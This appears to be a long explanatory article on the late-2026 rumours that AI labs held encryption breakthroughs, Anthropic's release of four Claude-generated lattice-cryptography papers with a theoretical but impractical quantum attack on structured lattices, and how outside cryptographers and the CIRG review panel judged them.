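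Google Research's six AI-generated papers, which may have helped to start that rumour, appeared in November. The Defiant described them as work on subexponential methods, whose running time grows more slowly than an exponential, and kept them separate from the talk of a polynomial-time algorithm. A subexponential attack does not necessarily make encryption unsafe. Factoring has had subexponential methods for decades, which is why an RSA key has to be about twelve times as long as an elliptic-curve key of similar strength. The papers did not make those methods any faster. A subexponential attack by ordinary computers on the elliptic curves in common use would be more alarming, because nobody had published one.

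### Elliptic curves and the warning about wallets

The labs' main public result on elliptic curves before late November was reassuring. The US National Security Agency had supplied unexplained "seed" numbers for the curves in a standard adopted in 2000, among them P-256 and P-384. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. On 16 October, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Human searchers had spent years following up an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase.

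Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. Anthropic could publish it in full because it doesn't help anyone attack anything. The result makes a deliberate backdoor much less plausible but doesn't change how hard the discrete logarithm problem is on these curves.

The same month, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave cryptocurrency owners a more worrying message about the safety of their wallets. A cryptographer at the exchange Coinbase replied that Drake's call for a "bunker mode" was "the very definition of FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), The Defiant reported.

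The public evidence in October favored the Coinbase cryptographer's position, because no lab had published anything that weakened the 256-bit curves behind Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures. But Drake and Buterin had a point about the stakes. A bank can cancel a fraudulent payment and replace a compromised key, but a thief who worked out a wallet's private key could move the coins immediately, and the owner would have no one to ask for them back.

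## How did the labs and outside experts respond in the first five days?

On Saturday 28 November, three days after Aaronson's first post, the Guardian reported that AI companies might be holding discoveries that could undermine the security of banks and governments. Aaronson told the newspaper there were well-founded rumours that powerful AI models had made breakthroughs on decades-old mathematical problems related to encryption. According to ynet's *פריצות הדרך והחשש הדרמטי* (2026), an Israeli account of the report, hackers might soon find it much easier to read bank transactions, diplomatic cables and private emails, depending on what the models had found.

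The Guardian's report also came with an estimate, absent from Aaronson's blog, that the disruption could begin within a few months. ynet attributes the estimate to leading experts, including Aaronson. Cole (2026), in *Ai Labs Bombshell*, credited it to Aaronson, as did Faisal (2026), in *AI Labs Are Sitting on Encryption 'Bombshells,' Top Scientist Warns*, under a headline that gave banks "months, not years". In that week's posts, Aaronson had set no date for a dangerous break and had said that the one result he expected soon threatened nothing in use. The News International's *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026) quoted his uncertainty about the details but left out that reassurance, which he had published the day before.

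The rumour had also become broader. The News International wrote that several researchers had heard "well-attested rumours" of algorithms that break public-key cryptography in polynomial time. A bank can't tell from such a general rumour which of its systems to replace. Stoxos' *Εταιρείες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης ενδέχεται να έχουν λύσει μαθηματικούς γρίφους* (2026), a Greek account of the Guardian's report, included the scientists' warning that the damage would depend on which algorithms a discovery affected. CoinLab's *Aaronson says AI labs likely hold cryptography breakthroughs* (2026) pointed out that nobody could say which algorithms those were.

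Elon Musk, who controls the social network X, amplified the claim, and by the weekend people were saying AI had cracked factoring, according to Barlark's *Scott Aaronson Is Virtually Certain. The Evidence Is Not Available* (2026), an article on an AI-written satirical site. Musk brought the story a very large audience, but there is no sign that he had information of his own.

### What the companies told reporters

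Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic confirmed anything in these five days. Wisevoter's *Scott Aaronson Says AI Labs Hold Crypto Breakthroughs* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither company had confirmed the advances. Faisal repeated this the next day and added that no AI company had announced that it could break modern encryption. Barlark wrote that the two companies "have not commented", which is a slightly stronger claim because a company can comment without confirming anything.

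Neither description is a denial, and these articles do not report one. They also leave Google's position unclear, because they name only OpenAI and Anthropic as not having confirmed or commented. Google had published findings on 1,024-bit RSA earlier in the month, but that does not show whether it had other findings.

A lab's silence was only weak evidence that it had a serious unpublished result, because companies rarely discuss unreleased research. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a lab with such a result would stay silent 95% of the time and a lab without one would stay silent 80% of the time, someone who started out 50% sure that a lab had one should become only about 54% sure after hearing nothing.

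Partial denials would also have been risky. If a company denied having a factoring algorithm but declined to discuss elliptic curves, codebreakers would know where to look. To keep its secrets, a company therefore has to refuse all such questions, including those it could truthfully answer with a no. This is a good reason for a lab to say nothing, but it left bank customers and wallet owners without reassurance from the people best placed to give it.

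Anthropic had already briefed many cryptographers on the lattice work, and it published the papers on 30 November. Anyone who took its silence to mean that it had an unpublished result would have been right, but would have had no grounds to conclude that the result was about RSA.

### The experts who found it plausible

Steven Murdoch, a professor of computer science at University College London, told the Guardian that people who thought AI couldn't do interesting mathematics were "definitely wrong at this stage". As a result, he said, "it's no longer clear where the limit is".

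Murdoch was saying that one old reason for dismissing the rumour no longer held. He did not claim that a lab had broken anything, and his remark doesn't depend on inside information. It also allows that factoring may be so hard that no amount of mathematical ability would produce a fast algorithm.

On Friday 27 November, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy asked on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme why nobody was talking about the problem "at the heart of protecting all our electronic secrets". He said some people were wondering whether the labs had "already solved it" and whether everyone had kept it quiet because the implications were so large.

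Du Sautoy is inferring from a gap, much as Schock said Aaronson did about OpenAI's October collection. Both arguments have the same weakness, because labs seldom announce their failures.

Anthropic and Google had both published work on codebreaking, so the labs had not avoided the subject entirely. Du Sautoy did not name the problem he had in mind in the quoted remarks, but if he meant factoring, he was right that no lab had announced a fast way to do it. His explanation was speculative, and he presented it as something that "some of us" were thinking.

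*MIT Technology Review*'s first explainer took the same side, with reservations. According to Barlark's summary, the magazine found no evidence beyond rumours but called the rumour "probably" credible. Barlark makes fun of the magazine for printing both judgements in one article, but they are compatible, because it could think the rumour likely given AI's recent results in mathematics and still admit it had seen no proof.

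The magazine's supporting evidence varied in strength. A mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is strong evidence of ability even though the proof doesn't help anyone factor numbers. Weis's factoring record from September is much weaker evidence because it involved no new algorithm.

The explainer also gave reasons not to panic. Even a polynomial-time algorithm might take thousands of years on the best supercomputer, and nobody would use such a machine "to crack into your Instagram DMs". Much web traffic had already moved to post-quantum key exchange, and iMessage and WhatsApp don't rely on RSA.

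These points are reassuring for most people, but they have limits. If breaking one key cost, say, $10 million, an attacker would ignore private messages but might pay to break the key that a large software company uses to sign its updates. And avoiding RSA helps only if the undisclosed result affects RSA. WhatsApp has long used elliptic curves, which wouldn't help if the result affected those instead.

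### What the doubters rejected

Alan Woodward, a professor of computer science at the University of Surrey, said that discoveries were unlikely to undo encryption "by the end of the week". His remark was about timing, and is consistent with a lab having a major theoretical result and even with a practical attack arriving months later. The News International, however, presented it as rejecting the possibility that AI could break public-key cryptography in polynomial time.

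Charles Guillemet of Ledger rejected a different claim from Aaronson's. His phrase "exactly zero" referred to a published paper on the discrete logarithm problem, which protects Bitcoin's signatures. He had also explained that Google Research's six AI-generated papers contain no faster way to factor. Anyone could read the papers and check both judgments without inside information.

Guillemet could therefore help establish whether a dangerous result had already been published, but not whether a lab had an unpublished one. His employer sells hardware wallets and would suffer if customers lost faith in elliptic curves, which is a reason to check his reasoning but not to reject it.

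Christopher Smith of Quantus was also skeptical. Doubt was reasonable for outsiders that week, because they had no algorithm to examine and no broken key to test.

The two camps disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Murdoch's view that nobody knows the limits of AI mathematics is compatible with Woodward's view that encryption would survive the week and Guillemet's view that the published papers were harmless. The camps mainly disagreed about how likely it was that a lab had an unpublished break of RSA or elliptic curves, and none of the three estimated that likelihood in these remarks.

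### Ready for what?

ynet's article quoted an expert warning that people "need to be prepared for something to pop up suddenly". The quote, a complete sentence in the Hebrew, appears in the subheading directly after du Sautoy's suggestion that everyone was keeping quiet, and ynet attributes it there only to "another" expert. The expert warns that news of a break may come with little notice, but doesn't assert that anyone has broken anything.

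Governments and banks had been preparing for quantum computers, whose progress they could follow year by year as engineers built larger machines. A mathematical discovery could come without that warning, because a new algorithm for ordinary computers could be usable as soon as someone wrote and tested a program. The usual migration timetables, with deadlines years away, therefore seemed riskier after November.

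*AI Assisted Hacking* (Verona, 2026) quotes Woodward as saying that organisations that are "agile and can change quickly will be safe", while "the laggards could get caught out". Engineers call the ability to change algorithms quickly cryptographic agility. An organisation first has to know where it uses each algorithm, which is difficult when the code is inside products bought from dozens of suppliers. It then needs software that lets it replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it, and a way to issue new keys to everyone who depends on the old ones.

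An organisation that spent five years moving everything to ML-KEM, with no means of changing again, would have migrated without becoming agile. The difference mattered in late November because only a small circle knew which family of systems was affected. Someone who had heard only about factoring would have recommended moving to lattices, but the first result to appear was about lattices.

Woodward's word "safe" is a little too strong for anyone whose old messages still contain valuable secrets, because new keys can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

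Barlark lists hospital networks and air traffic control among the places where quick changes are hardest. Both were slow to modernise long before Aaronson made his claim. Verona mentions offline storage as another precaution that many experts favour. This protects an archive from remote attackers, but a bank can't take its payments offline.

Clancy (2026), in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security*, reported that the Bank had already stressed the need for speed at an industry roundtable. Faisal put this advice alongside Aaronson's claim, but it is not evidence that the Bank knew of an AI breakthrough. Clancy's headline is about quantum security, which had concerned regulators for years.

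Verona also quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September. Attackers can use AI to break into computer systems without weakening any encryption, so this warning doesn't support the rumour either. It is a good reason to fix ordinary security holes, though that would have been sensible without the rumour.

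### A link posted on Sunday

In their quoted remarks, Murdoch, du Sautoy and Woodward did not claim to have seen an unpublished result. They were applying general expertise to a rumour, as *MIT Technology Review* was. Aaronson had specific information about one result, though he had not read the paper. The cryptographers Anthropic had briefed knew the most, but they could hardly join the argument before the company published.

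On Sunday 29 November, Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who had broken the factoring record in September, set off another round of speculation by posting a link to the new website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The site described 21 cryptographers "aiming to review and help navigate cryptanalytic advances" and promised a statement. Barlark notes that the group had not yet published one.

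People understandably read the post as an announcement, since Weis, an Anthropic employee, was pointing to a panel with "incident" in its name after days of rumours about the company. He later clarified that the panel had no official link to Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement.

His correction dealt with what the post meant and who ran the group, but he did not deny that there was something to review, and CIRG soon published an assessment of Anthropic's lattice papers. Those who guessed on Sunday that a result was coming were right. The panel's existence was better evidence of this than most of what the experts had told reporters, because 21 busy cryptographers are unlikely to organise and set up a website over a rumour alone. But nothing on the site suggested that the result was a break of RSA.

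The first solid detail leaked through Charles Hoskinson, one of the briefed cryptographers. Aaronson recounts that Hoskinson posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title on X. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a text but that should not reveal the text, so Hoskinson could later prove that he had known the title when he posted. But if the text is predictable, someone can guess it and confirm the guess by computing the hash. Michael DeBono guessed the title this way with help from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable model. The title he recovered was about quantum algorithms for lattices and mentioned neither factoring nor elliptic curves.

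## What did Anthropic publish on 30 November?

By the morning of Monday 30 November, two different stories about the rumoured breakthrough were circulating. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*, reports that Elon Musk wrote over the weekend that he had heard from a "few people" that an AI lab could break 2,048-bit RSA. But the paper title that Michael DeBono had recovered from Charles Hoskinson's hash was about lattices.

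Reuters soon reported in *Anthropic plans announcement around ‘the security of post-quantum encryption’, sources say* (2026) that Anthropic was about to make an announcement about post-quantum encryption, citing three people familiar with the matter. This supported the lattice story over Musk's version, because RSA is not post-quantum. Reuters could not find out what the problem was, and its sources said that much depended on whether the flaw was only theoretical or could be readily exploited by an attacker. Anthropic, the White House cyber office, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and NIST did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

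The same day, Nadim Kobeissi, the cryptographer who created the encrypted chat app Cryptocat, wrote on X that he had seen the unreleased paper. He thought the result had come entirely from prompting Claude, according to Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026).

### How the title leaked

Hoskinson, who founded the cryptocurrency Cardano, was using his hash as what cryptographers call a commitment. Once he had posted it, he couldn't switch to a different title, because finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible. Other people also can't run the calculation backwards to get the text from the hash. Even a tiny change to the text gives an unrelated hash. For example, SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3.

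But computers can test guesses very quickly. If a title has 20 places where the wording might vary, with four plausible choices at each, there are about 1.1 trillion possible titles. A chip that tests a billion a second would try them all in about 18 minutes. Aaronson wrote that DeBono succeeded "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be".

Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random number to the title before hashing it and keeping the number secret until he revealed the title. With a 128-bit number, DeBono would have had to try up to 2^128 hashes for each candidate title.

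Huxiu's *Anthropic发布四篇格密码学论文* (2026), a Chinese account of the affair, dates the hash to mid-November, which looks like a mistake. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID, and the ID of Hoskinson's post corresponds to the evening of Sunday 29 November in the United States. DeBono posted his solution about ten and a half hours later.

How Hoskinson knew the title is also less clear than it first seemed. Aaronson originally described him as one of the many cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, but called him only "a cryptocurrency executive" in a later version of the post, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). The matching hash proves that Hoskinson had the exact title, but he could have got it without reading the paper or hearing from Anthropic.

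The leaked title began "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices and Module Lattices", and then limited the module lattices to those "of Small Rank Over Power-of-Two Cyclotomic Rings". Module lattices are the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Their tables of coefficients split into square blocks. The degree is the width of a block, and the rank is roughly the number of blocks along each side of the table. The cyclotomic ring is the algebra that produces the shifted rows and sign changes inside each block. So a specialist could tell from the title that the paper was about the type of lattice in the new standards and that the algorithm needed a quantum computer, but not whether the attack would work on a real key.

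The final title of Anthropic's paper was *Galactic quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral and module lattices*. "Galactic" means that the algorithm is useless at practical sizes. The title does not mention the restrictions on rank and ring.

### Four papers and their proofs

According to Huxiu, Anthropic put the papers in a public code repository at 22:47 UTC (5:47 p.m. in Washington). The papers total 541 pages.

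| Paper | Pages | Main theorems | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Galactic quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral and module lattices* | 283 | 81 | A quantum algorithm that is faster in theory on some structured-lattice problems |
| *Approximate search SVP reduces to SIS and SIVP and, quantumly, to LWE and GapSVP* | 114 | 24 | Anyone who could solve certain random problems could also find very short vectors in any lattice |
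| *A converse of the dual attack, and a quantum equivalence of SIVP and LWE* | 95 | 19 | Two central lattice problems are equally hard for quantum computers when the errors are small |
| *Public-key encryption from GapSVP within Õ(n), classically* | 49 | 8 | An encryption system with a stronger security guarantee |

Anthropic states in the repository that "an internal research Claude model" discovered the results and that AI models wrote the formal proofs. This fits what Kobeissi had said that morning. Huxiu credits Anthropic's staff with posing the questions, organising the checking and handling the disclosure.

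The formal proofs cover all 132 main theorems and 190 intermediate statements. The proof checker Lean can verify them all in a little over an hour on a machine with 12 processor cores and 12 gigabytes of memory. So, unlike with Daniel Simon's paper in August, nobody had to wait to learn whether Anthropic's theorems were true.

Lean can't check that a formal theorem means the same as the English sentence in the paper, and Anthropic tells readers to judge that for themselves. For instance, if the English sentence covered lattices of any small rank but the formal version applied only to rank one, Lean would still accept a proof that established less than the paper claimed. An expert has to read the definitions to rule this out, but that is far less work than checking 541 pages of argument.

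### What the algorithm achieves

Anthropic's quantum attack applies to some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the structured forms of learning with errors, and to the related task of finding short vectors in module lattices. It takes quasi-polynomial time as the degree grows, provided that the rank stays fixed, while the best earlier quantum attacks on these problems took exponential time.

For a fixed rank, the algorithm takes roughly n^(c log2 n) steps, where n is the degree and c is a constant. That is 2^(64c) steps at degree 256 and 2^(81c) at degree 512. Doubling the degree therefore raises the exponent by only about 27%, while in an ordinary exponential attack it would double the exponent. Larger blocks would add much less security against this algorithm than cryptographers used to expect.

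But the cost at any real size depends on c. If c were 1, the attack at degree 256 would take 2^64 steps, a number that large organisations can manage on ordinary computers. If c were 20, it would take 2^1280, which no conceivable machine could carry out. (These values are only illustrations.)

Ryan notes that Anthropic explicitly says in the main paper that the attack is impractical at the sizes ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. The standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, and the algorithm becomes faster than older methods only at extremely large degrees, as in the earlier crossover example.

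Huxiu reports that, according to the paper, a single run of one component would require about 2^840 copies of a quantum state on a lattice with 1,024 dimensions. It also reports the paper's figure for ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of that standard: some stages of the attack would involve lattices with more than 2^10400 dimensions. Nobody could write down even one point in such a lattice, because it would have far more coordinates than there are atoms in the observable universe.

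Rank is the other major limit. On Monday afternoon, when Aaronson had only the leaked title, he wrote that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". After the release he qualified this substantially, adding that the running time is exponential in some power of the rank, which he called the most important new information. Tsai quotes him as saying that the effect on encryption might "**strongly** depend" on whether anyone can improve this. All three versions of ML-KEM have a degree of 256 and reach higher security through higher ranks (2, 3 and 4), so the attack is much slower against the stronger versions.

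Ryan explains that the size of the errors and the range of numbers in each system's equations can also determine whether the method works at all. He says the results could affect the security analysis of a third signature standard, FN-DSA, which relies on a different structured-lattice problem called NTRU. In the published accounts of its statement, Anthropic names only ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

### Why three of the papers were good news

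The other three papers are about how lattice problems relate to one another, which cryptographers study through reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B turns any method for solving B into a method for solving A, so if A is hard, B must be hard too.

In SVP, the shortest vector problem, the task is to find the shortest step between two points of a lattice. In its approximate form, any step within a certain factor of the shortest is enough. In GapSVP, the task is only to decide whether the shortest step is short or long, without finding it. SIVP requires finding a full set of short steps in independent directions. In SIS, the short integer solution problem, the task is to multiply given random vectors by small whole numbers so that the results add up to zero in clock arithmetic.

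A key generator makes random SIS or LWE problems, so a designer needs random cases to be hard. Hardness in a few exceptional lattices would not protect a typical key. In the second paper, Anthropic proves that a method for solving random SIS problems would also find nearly shortest vectors in every lattice, including the most difficult ones. A quantum computer could do the same with a method for solving LWE. In the third paper, Anthropic shows that LWE with small errors is as hard as SIVP for quantum computers, and no harder.

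The fourth paper describes an encryption system that is secure if GapSVP is hard within a factor of about n, the number of dimensions, ignoring logarithmic terms. In a thousand dimensions, someone who could break the system could also distinguish a lattice whose shortest step has length 1 from one whose shortest step is longer than roughly 1,000. The problem is harder for smaller factors, so a system that needs only a small factor rests on a safer assumption. The word "classically" in the title means that the security proof doesn't rely on a quantum computer.

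All this makes unstructured lattices a better-understood foundation, but it doesn't prove them secure. Proofs of this kind also tend to give bounds too loose for engineers to use when choosing a key size.

Similar proofs for structured systems assume that finding short vectors in structured lattices is hard. Anthropic's quantum algorithm solves versions of this problem in quasi-polynomial time, so those proofs now offer less assurance against quantum computers. This is how the same release could lower confidence in structured lattices and raise it in unstructured ones.

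Switching to unstructured lattices would require much larger keys. FrodoKEM, the best-known key-agreement system based on them, has a public key of 9,616 bytes in its smallest standard version, compared with 800 bytes for ML-KEM-512. One option outside lattices is HQC, which NIST has already chosen as a backup, as Otto (2026) points out in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*.

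### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic announced the papers on X. It said that the algorithm was faster only for keys much larger than those in use, and remained far slower than existing attacks on keys of practical size. It wrote that the results "do not have practical consequences for today's security systems". Many people had reason to want that reassurance, because by December, according to Huxiu, 73% of the human traffic on the internet company Cloudflare's network used post-quantum encryption.

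The company also said, as CIRG reported, that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. This is useful evidence, because researchers seldom publish their failures and a model that had just produced such a surprising algorithm was presumably good at finding attacks. It would be more useful if outsiders knew how long the model was run and on which systems.

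Anthropic had also tried to turn the main result into a practical threat, without success. This shows that its staff and models did not find a way by the end of November. It does not establish that the method "could not become a real-world threat", which is how Otto describes the company's conclusion. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon.

Anthropic seems to have accepted that someone might extend the method, because it said that the papers lowered its "long-term confidence" in structured lattices. For now, it still counted ML-KEM and ML-DSA among "the strongest public key algorithms available".

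Two days later, the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), from Anthropic and seven other technology companies, urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. Anthropic had just expressed doubts about these systems, but a quantum computer far smaller than the one its algorithm needs would break RSA and elliptic curves. An organisation that delayed its migration because of the lattice papers would therefore be keeping the weaker protection.

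Anthropic had sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. HAWK's designers had had more than a month, though users didn't need time to install a fix in either case. The two weeks let the cryptographers examine the work and publish an assessment on the same day as the papers. The dates also fit Aaronson's account, since outsiders had had the drafts for nine days when he wrote on 25 November that several sources had told him about a bombshell.

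Anthropic's reassurance about "today's security systems" applied only to "these results", meaning the four lattice papers. Those papers have nothing to do with RSA or elliptic curves, so readers worried about Musk's version of the rumour learned that these results were harmless, but not whether Anthropic had found anything else. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found something else.

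## How did outside cryptographers judge the lattice papers?

Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling its own attack harmless, so readers needed an independent opinion. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published one the same day, and other cryptographers gave theirs to reporters or on blogs over the next few days. They agreed with Anthropic that nobody's data was in danger, but differed over whether structured lattices are a sensible foundation for the next few decades of encryption.

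### Who sat on the panel

CIRG lists 21 members, most of them professors in the United States, Europe and Singapore, with a few from industry. Several are leading authorities on lattices. Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research introduced Ring-LWE in 2010 with Oded Regev, and Lyubashevsky later helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Phong Nguyen, of Inria in Paris, is known for breaking lattice systems. Matthew Green, who had assessed the HAWK attack in July, is also a member. Few of the 21 are known mainly for quantum algorithms, Aaronson's field.

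Some members were therefore assessing an attack on problems they had introduced or standards they had helped write, so they had a reason to hope the standards would survive. But few other people could have judged the work in two weeks, and the members' advice to NIST, the US standards agency, was not especially protective of ML-KEM.

The panel is independent of Anthropic, and its members serve in a personal capacity. They advise on how to disclose a break, tell the people affected and plan for the next one. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, pointed out that the website did not explain how the group would choose its cases or whether it had any formal authority.

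Anthropic chose who saw the drafts first. CIRG wrote that the company had shared the results with "several of us" on 16 November, so some members had two weeks with the papers and others may have had much less. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026), an article written with AI tools, cryptographers learned of the finding after "Lattice Frontier", a mid-November workshop at MIT. CIRG has not described how it was founded, but these dates suggest it grew out of the briefings.

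### What the panel concluded

CIRG called the main result a "claim" and did not report checking the proofs itself. It had little need to, because the proof checker Lean had already verified them. The panel spent most of its statement on how much computing an attack on a real key would take and what engineers should do about it, which a proof checker can't determine.

The panel found that Anthropic's attack needs "vastly more computation" than the best earlier attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are already far from feasible. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards. The 302-digit number Otto gave readers is 2^1000 written out, so it greatly understates what the attack needs. Cryptographers usually estimate that the best earlier attacks on ML-KEM-512 take between 2^120 and 2^150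 steps, depending on what they count as a step. If every atom in the observable universe had carried out a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would be about 2^385.

CIRG's members used AI models to help optimise the attack before they estimated the resources it would need. An outsider who spent a week improving the algorithm would therefore be unlikely to make the attack practical.

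The attack also needs a large quantum computer, and the panel noted that a quantum operation takes far more resources than an ordinary one. Counting steps alone therefore makes Anthropic's algorithm look better than it is when compared with algorithms that run on ordinary computers.

Because the attack slows sharply as the number of blocks rises, the standards' higher security levels resist it much better. CIRG recommended that anyone adopting the standards choose the highest level their application can support. ML-KEM's highest level uses four blocks along each side of the table, compared with two at its lowest. The public key grows from 800 bytes to 1,568, which most connections can easily handle.

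The panel advised organisations to keep replacing RSA and elliptic curves, and to build systems that let them swap algorithms quickly. It "strongly" recommended that NIST and similar bodies standardise more public-key systems based on diverse designs, even if these are less efficient.

CIRG also asked the AI labs to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Anthropic had reported finding no better attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG counted this, together with the company's new theorems, as "meaningful evidence" that systems based on such lattices are secure against quantum computers.

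### "Larger than the Earth"

The most widely repeated judgment came from Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, who told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more". If anything, that understates the size, since the Earth has about 2^166 atoms and Inquisitr reports that the machine would need many more than the observable universe contains.

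Three researchers who had reviewed the paper told NPR that the attack was possible in theory but completely impractical. One reviewer who had seen the findings before their release also said that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise". About an hour before the papers came out, Constantin (2026) reported in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* that Nadim Kobeissi, another early reader, had called the result "very significant". In the same article, Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT explains that the work won't threaten today's encryption. Both assessments can be right, since an attack can surprise theorists even if it is too impractical to use.

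These judgments are not fully independent. Vaikuntanathan, Kalai and Justin Thaler are all members of CIRG, and Thaler works at both Georgetown University and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz Says Anthropic Result Does Not Change Current Security Estimates* (2026), the firm's own statement left the security estimates unchanged for ML-KEM, ML-DSA and Jolt, a proof system the firm develops, but raised longer-term questions about module lattices. The firm's conclusion closely matches the panel's, but the two shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

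Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits, who is not on the panel, came to much the same view. He asked whether the results break the standards and answered "Not yet." He thought the standards' key strengths should be reassessed and called the papers a new line of attack that researchers would have to explore. Ben-Sasson, a cryptographer with nearly three decades of experience, also saw no immediate threat but thought the breakthrough too important to dismiss.

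In CIRG's account, the attack is harmless because of the number of steps, but some press coverage gave a different reason. According to Inquisitr's summary, Politico reported that Anthropic considered the findings theoretical because its models could solve only some of the equations needed to break the standards. This makes it sound as if solving a few more equations would complete the attack.

KQED's *Anthropic Has Found a Theoretical Way to Crack Advanced Encryption* said the attack might never be usable, while CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements "in the near future". Both forecasts could be right, because researchers could improve the attack from, say, 2^5000 steps to 2^1000 without making any key less secure.

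### Were structured lattices a mistake?

Aaronson was much more pessimistic. He declared that the structured problems were no longer hard for quantum computers, and he expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices. He felt that the news had vindicated his complaint about NIST's choice. He dates that complaint to 2022, when the agency selected the algorithms it later standardized.

He was right about where trouble would appear. He had objected that extra structure might admit "some clever algorithm", and CIRG confirmed that Anthropic's improvement exploits the kind of structure the standards use. In a footnote, the panel also mentioned separate attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers, build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and are only slightly faster than exponential. The theoretical case for structured lattices had therefore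 weakened twice in one season, by unrelated routes, while Anthropic's papers strengthened the case for unstructured ones.

His verdict on hardness holds best for Ring-LWE, which has a single block. He qualified it for Module-LWE in an update after the paper came out. In that update, which Tsai reproduces, he also directed readers to commentary by Peikert, one of the panel's lattice specialists.

He also argued that the huge constants in such algorithms often come down. They often do, but in this algorithm the constant is in the exponent, which makes the gap hard to close. To match the older attacks on ML-KEM-512, someone would have to cut an exponent of more than 1,000 to 150 or less, a reduction of at least sevenfold. Between 2008 and 2016, researchers cut the exponent of the standard method for finding short lattice vectors by about 30%, and Claude's attack on HAWK achieved roughly the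 same reduction. A new algorithm usually has more room for improvement than a mature one, so these precedents may understate what an attacker could gain. They still suggest that closing the gap would take another major idea, and after this autumn nobody can safely assume that such an idea is decades away.

According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic still ranked ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key systems and treated its results as only a limited signal that someone might find weaknesses later. Ryan also thought the standards had "solid foundations". The practical reason to hold this view is that an attacker gains nothing from the new algorithm today.

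Aaronson would presumably accept that. He disputed the choice among the new systems, where the main argument for structure has always been size. To agree on a secret, one side sends a public key and the other sends back a reply. The table gives the sizes in bytes for the smallest standard version of three systems.

| System | Mathematical basis | Public key | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | Structured lattices | 800 | 768 |
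| HQC | Error-correcting codes | about 2,200 | about 4,400 |
| FrodoKEM-640 | Unstructured lattices | 9,616 | about 9,700 |

A browser can usually fit an 800-byte key into the first packet it sends to a website, but a FrodoKEM key takes about seven. Few people would notice the difference on a fast home connection, but companies that handle billions of connections a day would, and so would makers of small devices with little memory.

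Short keys probably improved security too. If keys had been twelve times as long, website operators would have had more reason to delay post-quantum encryption, and eavesdroppers could have recorded more traffic protected only by elliptic curves in the meantime. Anyone who thinks NIST should have insisted on unstructured lattices has to weigh that added exposure against a danger that is still theoretical.

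But the efficiency of structured lattices was a stronger reason to use them when the extra structure did not seem to weaken security. O'Shei (2026), in *Theoretical lattice speedups show why agility matters*, a short note on a personal blog, argues that if AI models keep finding algebraic shortcuts, the "performance bargain becomes harder to defend". CIRG accepted much of Aaronson's point when it advised standardising other designs "even at some cost in efficiency". However, the panel did not tell anyone to abandon structured lattices, and it recommended a variety of designs, whereas he had expected a switch to one alternative.

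The argument for variety is stronger. If Daniel Simon's claim in August had been right, longer lattice keys would not have helped, but a backup based on another branch of mathematics would have.

### Running two systems together

One of Aaronson's reasons for calm was that browsers pair ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, but that pairing would not protect anyone from an improved version of Anthropic's attack. Any quantum computer able to run the attack could also run Shor's algorithm and break the elliptic curve. O'Shei calls hybrids of classical and post-quantum mathematics, in systems that can swap algorithms easily, "the only sensible defense". Such hybrids defend well against programming errors and unexpected attacks on ordinary computers, but to withstand a quantum attack on lattices, both halves must be post-quantum and rest on different mathematics.

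CIRG's recommendation to combine systems with "different mathematical foundations" is broad enough to cover such a pair. Public keys for ML-KEM-512 and HQC would total about 3,000 bytes, less than a third the size of FrodoKEM's, and an attacker would have to break both the lattice system and the code-based one. HQC's designers, like ML-KEM's, used a repeating pattern to keep its keys short, but no one has published an attack that exploits both patterns.

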